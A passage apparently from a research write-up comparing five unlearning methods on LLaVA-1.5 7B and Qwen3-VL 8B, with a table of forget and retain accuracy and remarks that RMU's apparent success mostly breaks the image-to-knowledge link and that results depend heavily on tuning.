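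Comparisons between generations of models are easier to find but harder to interpret. Chew and colleagues tested nine removal methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B, which builds on Llama 2 7B, and on Qwen3-VL 8B. Alibaba reports training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly 4,500 per parameter for an 8B model, compared with 286 for Llama 2 7B. The table shows accuracy for five of the methods on classification questions that include an image. All the questions are about real people, places and other things that the models knew from pretraining.

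| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B, forget | LLaVA-1.5 7B, retain | Qwen3-VL 8B, forget | Qwen3-VL 8B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75% | 72% | 89% | 87% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 4% | 48% | 14% | 57% |
| SCRUB | 19% | 70% | 3% | 84% |
| KL Min | 47% | 69% | 89% | 87% |
| RMU | 5% | 66% | 2% | 84% |
| MANU | 60% | 64% | 50% | 76% |

KL Min has some effect on the older model and none on the newer one, while SCRUB removes more from the newer model and does less damage to it. RMU seems to work very well on both when the questions include a picture, but it mostly breaks the link between the picture and the knowledge. When Chew and colleagues asked about the same things in text alone, RMU had lowered accuracy only from 80% to 74% in LLaVA and from 86% to 84% in Qwen.

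Unlearning results depend as much on the settings as on the method. On LLaVA, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but KL Min did much better at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Chew and colleagues therefore tuned each method separately. A test across pretraining checkpoints would also require separate tuning.
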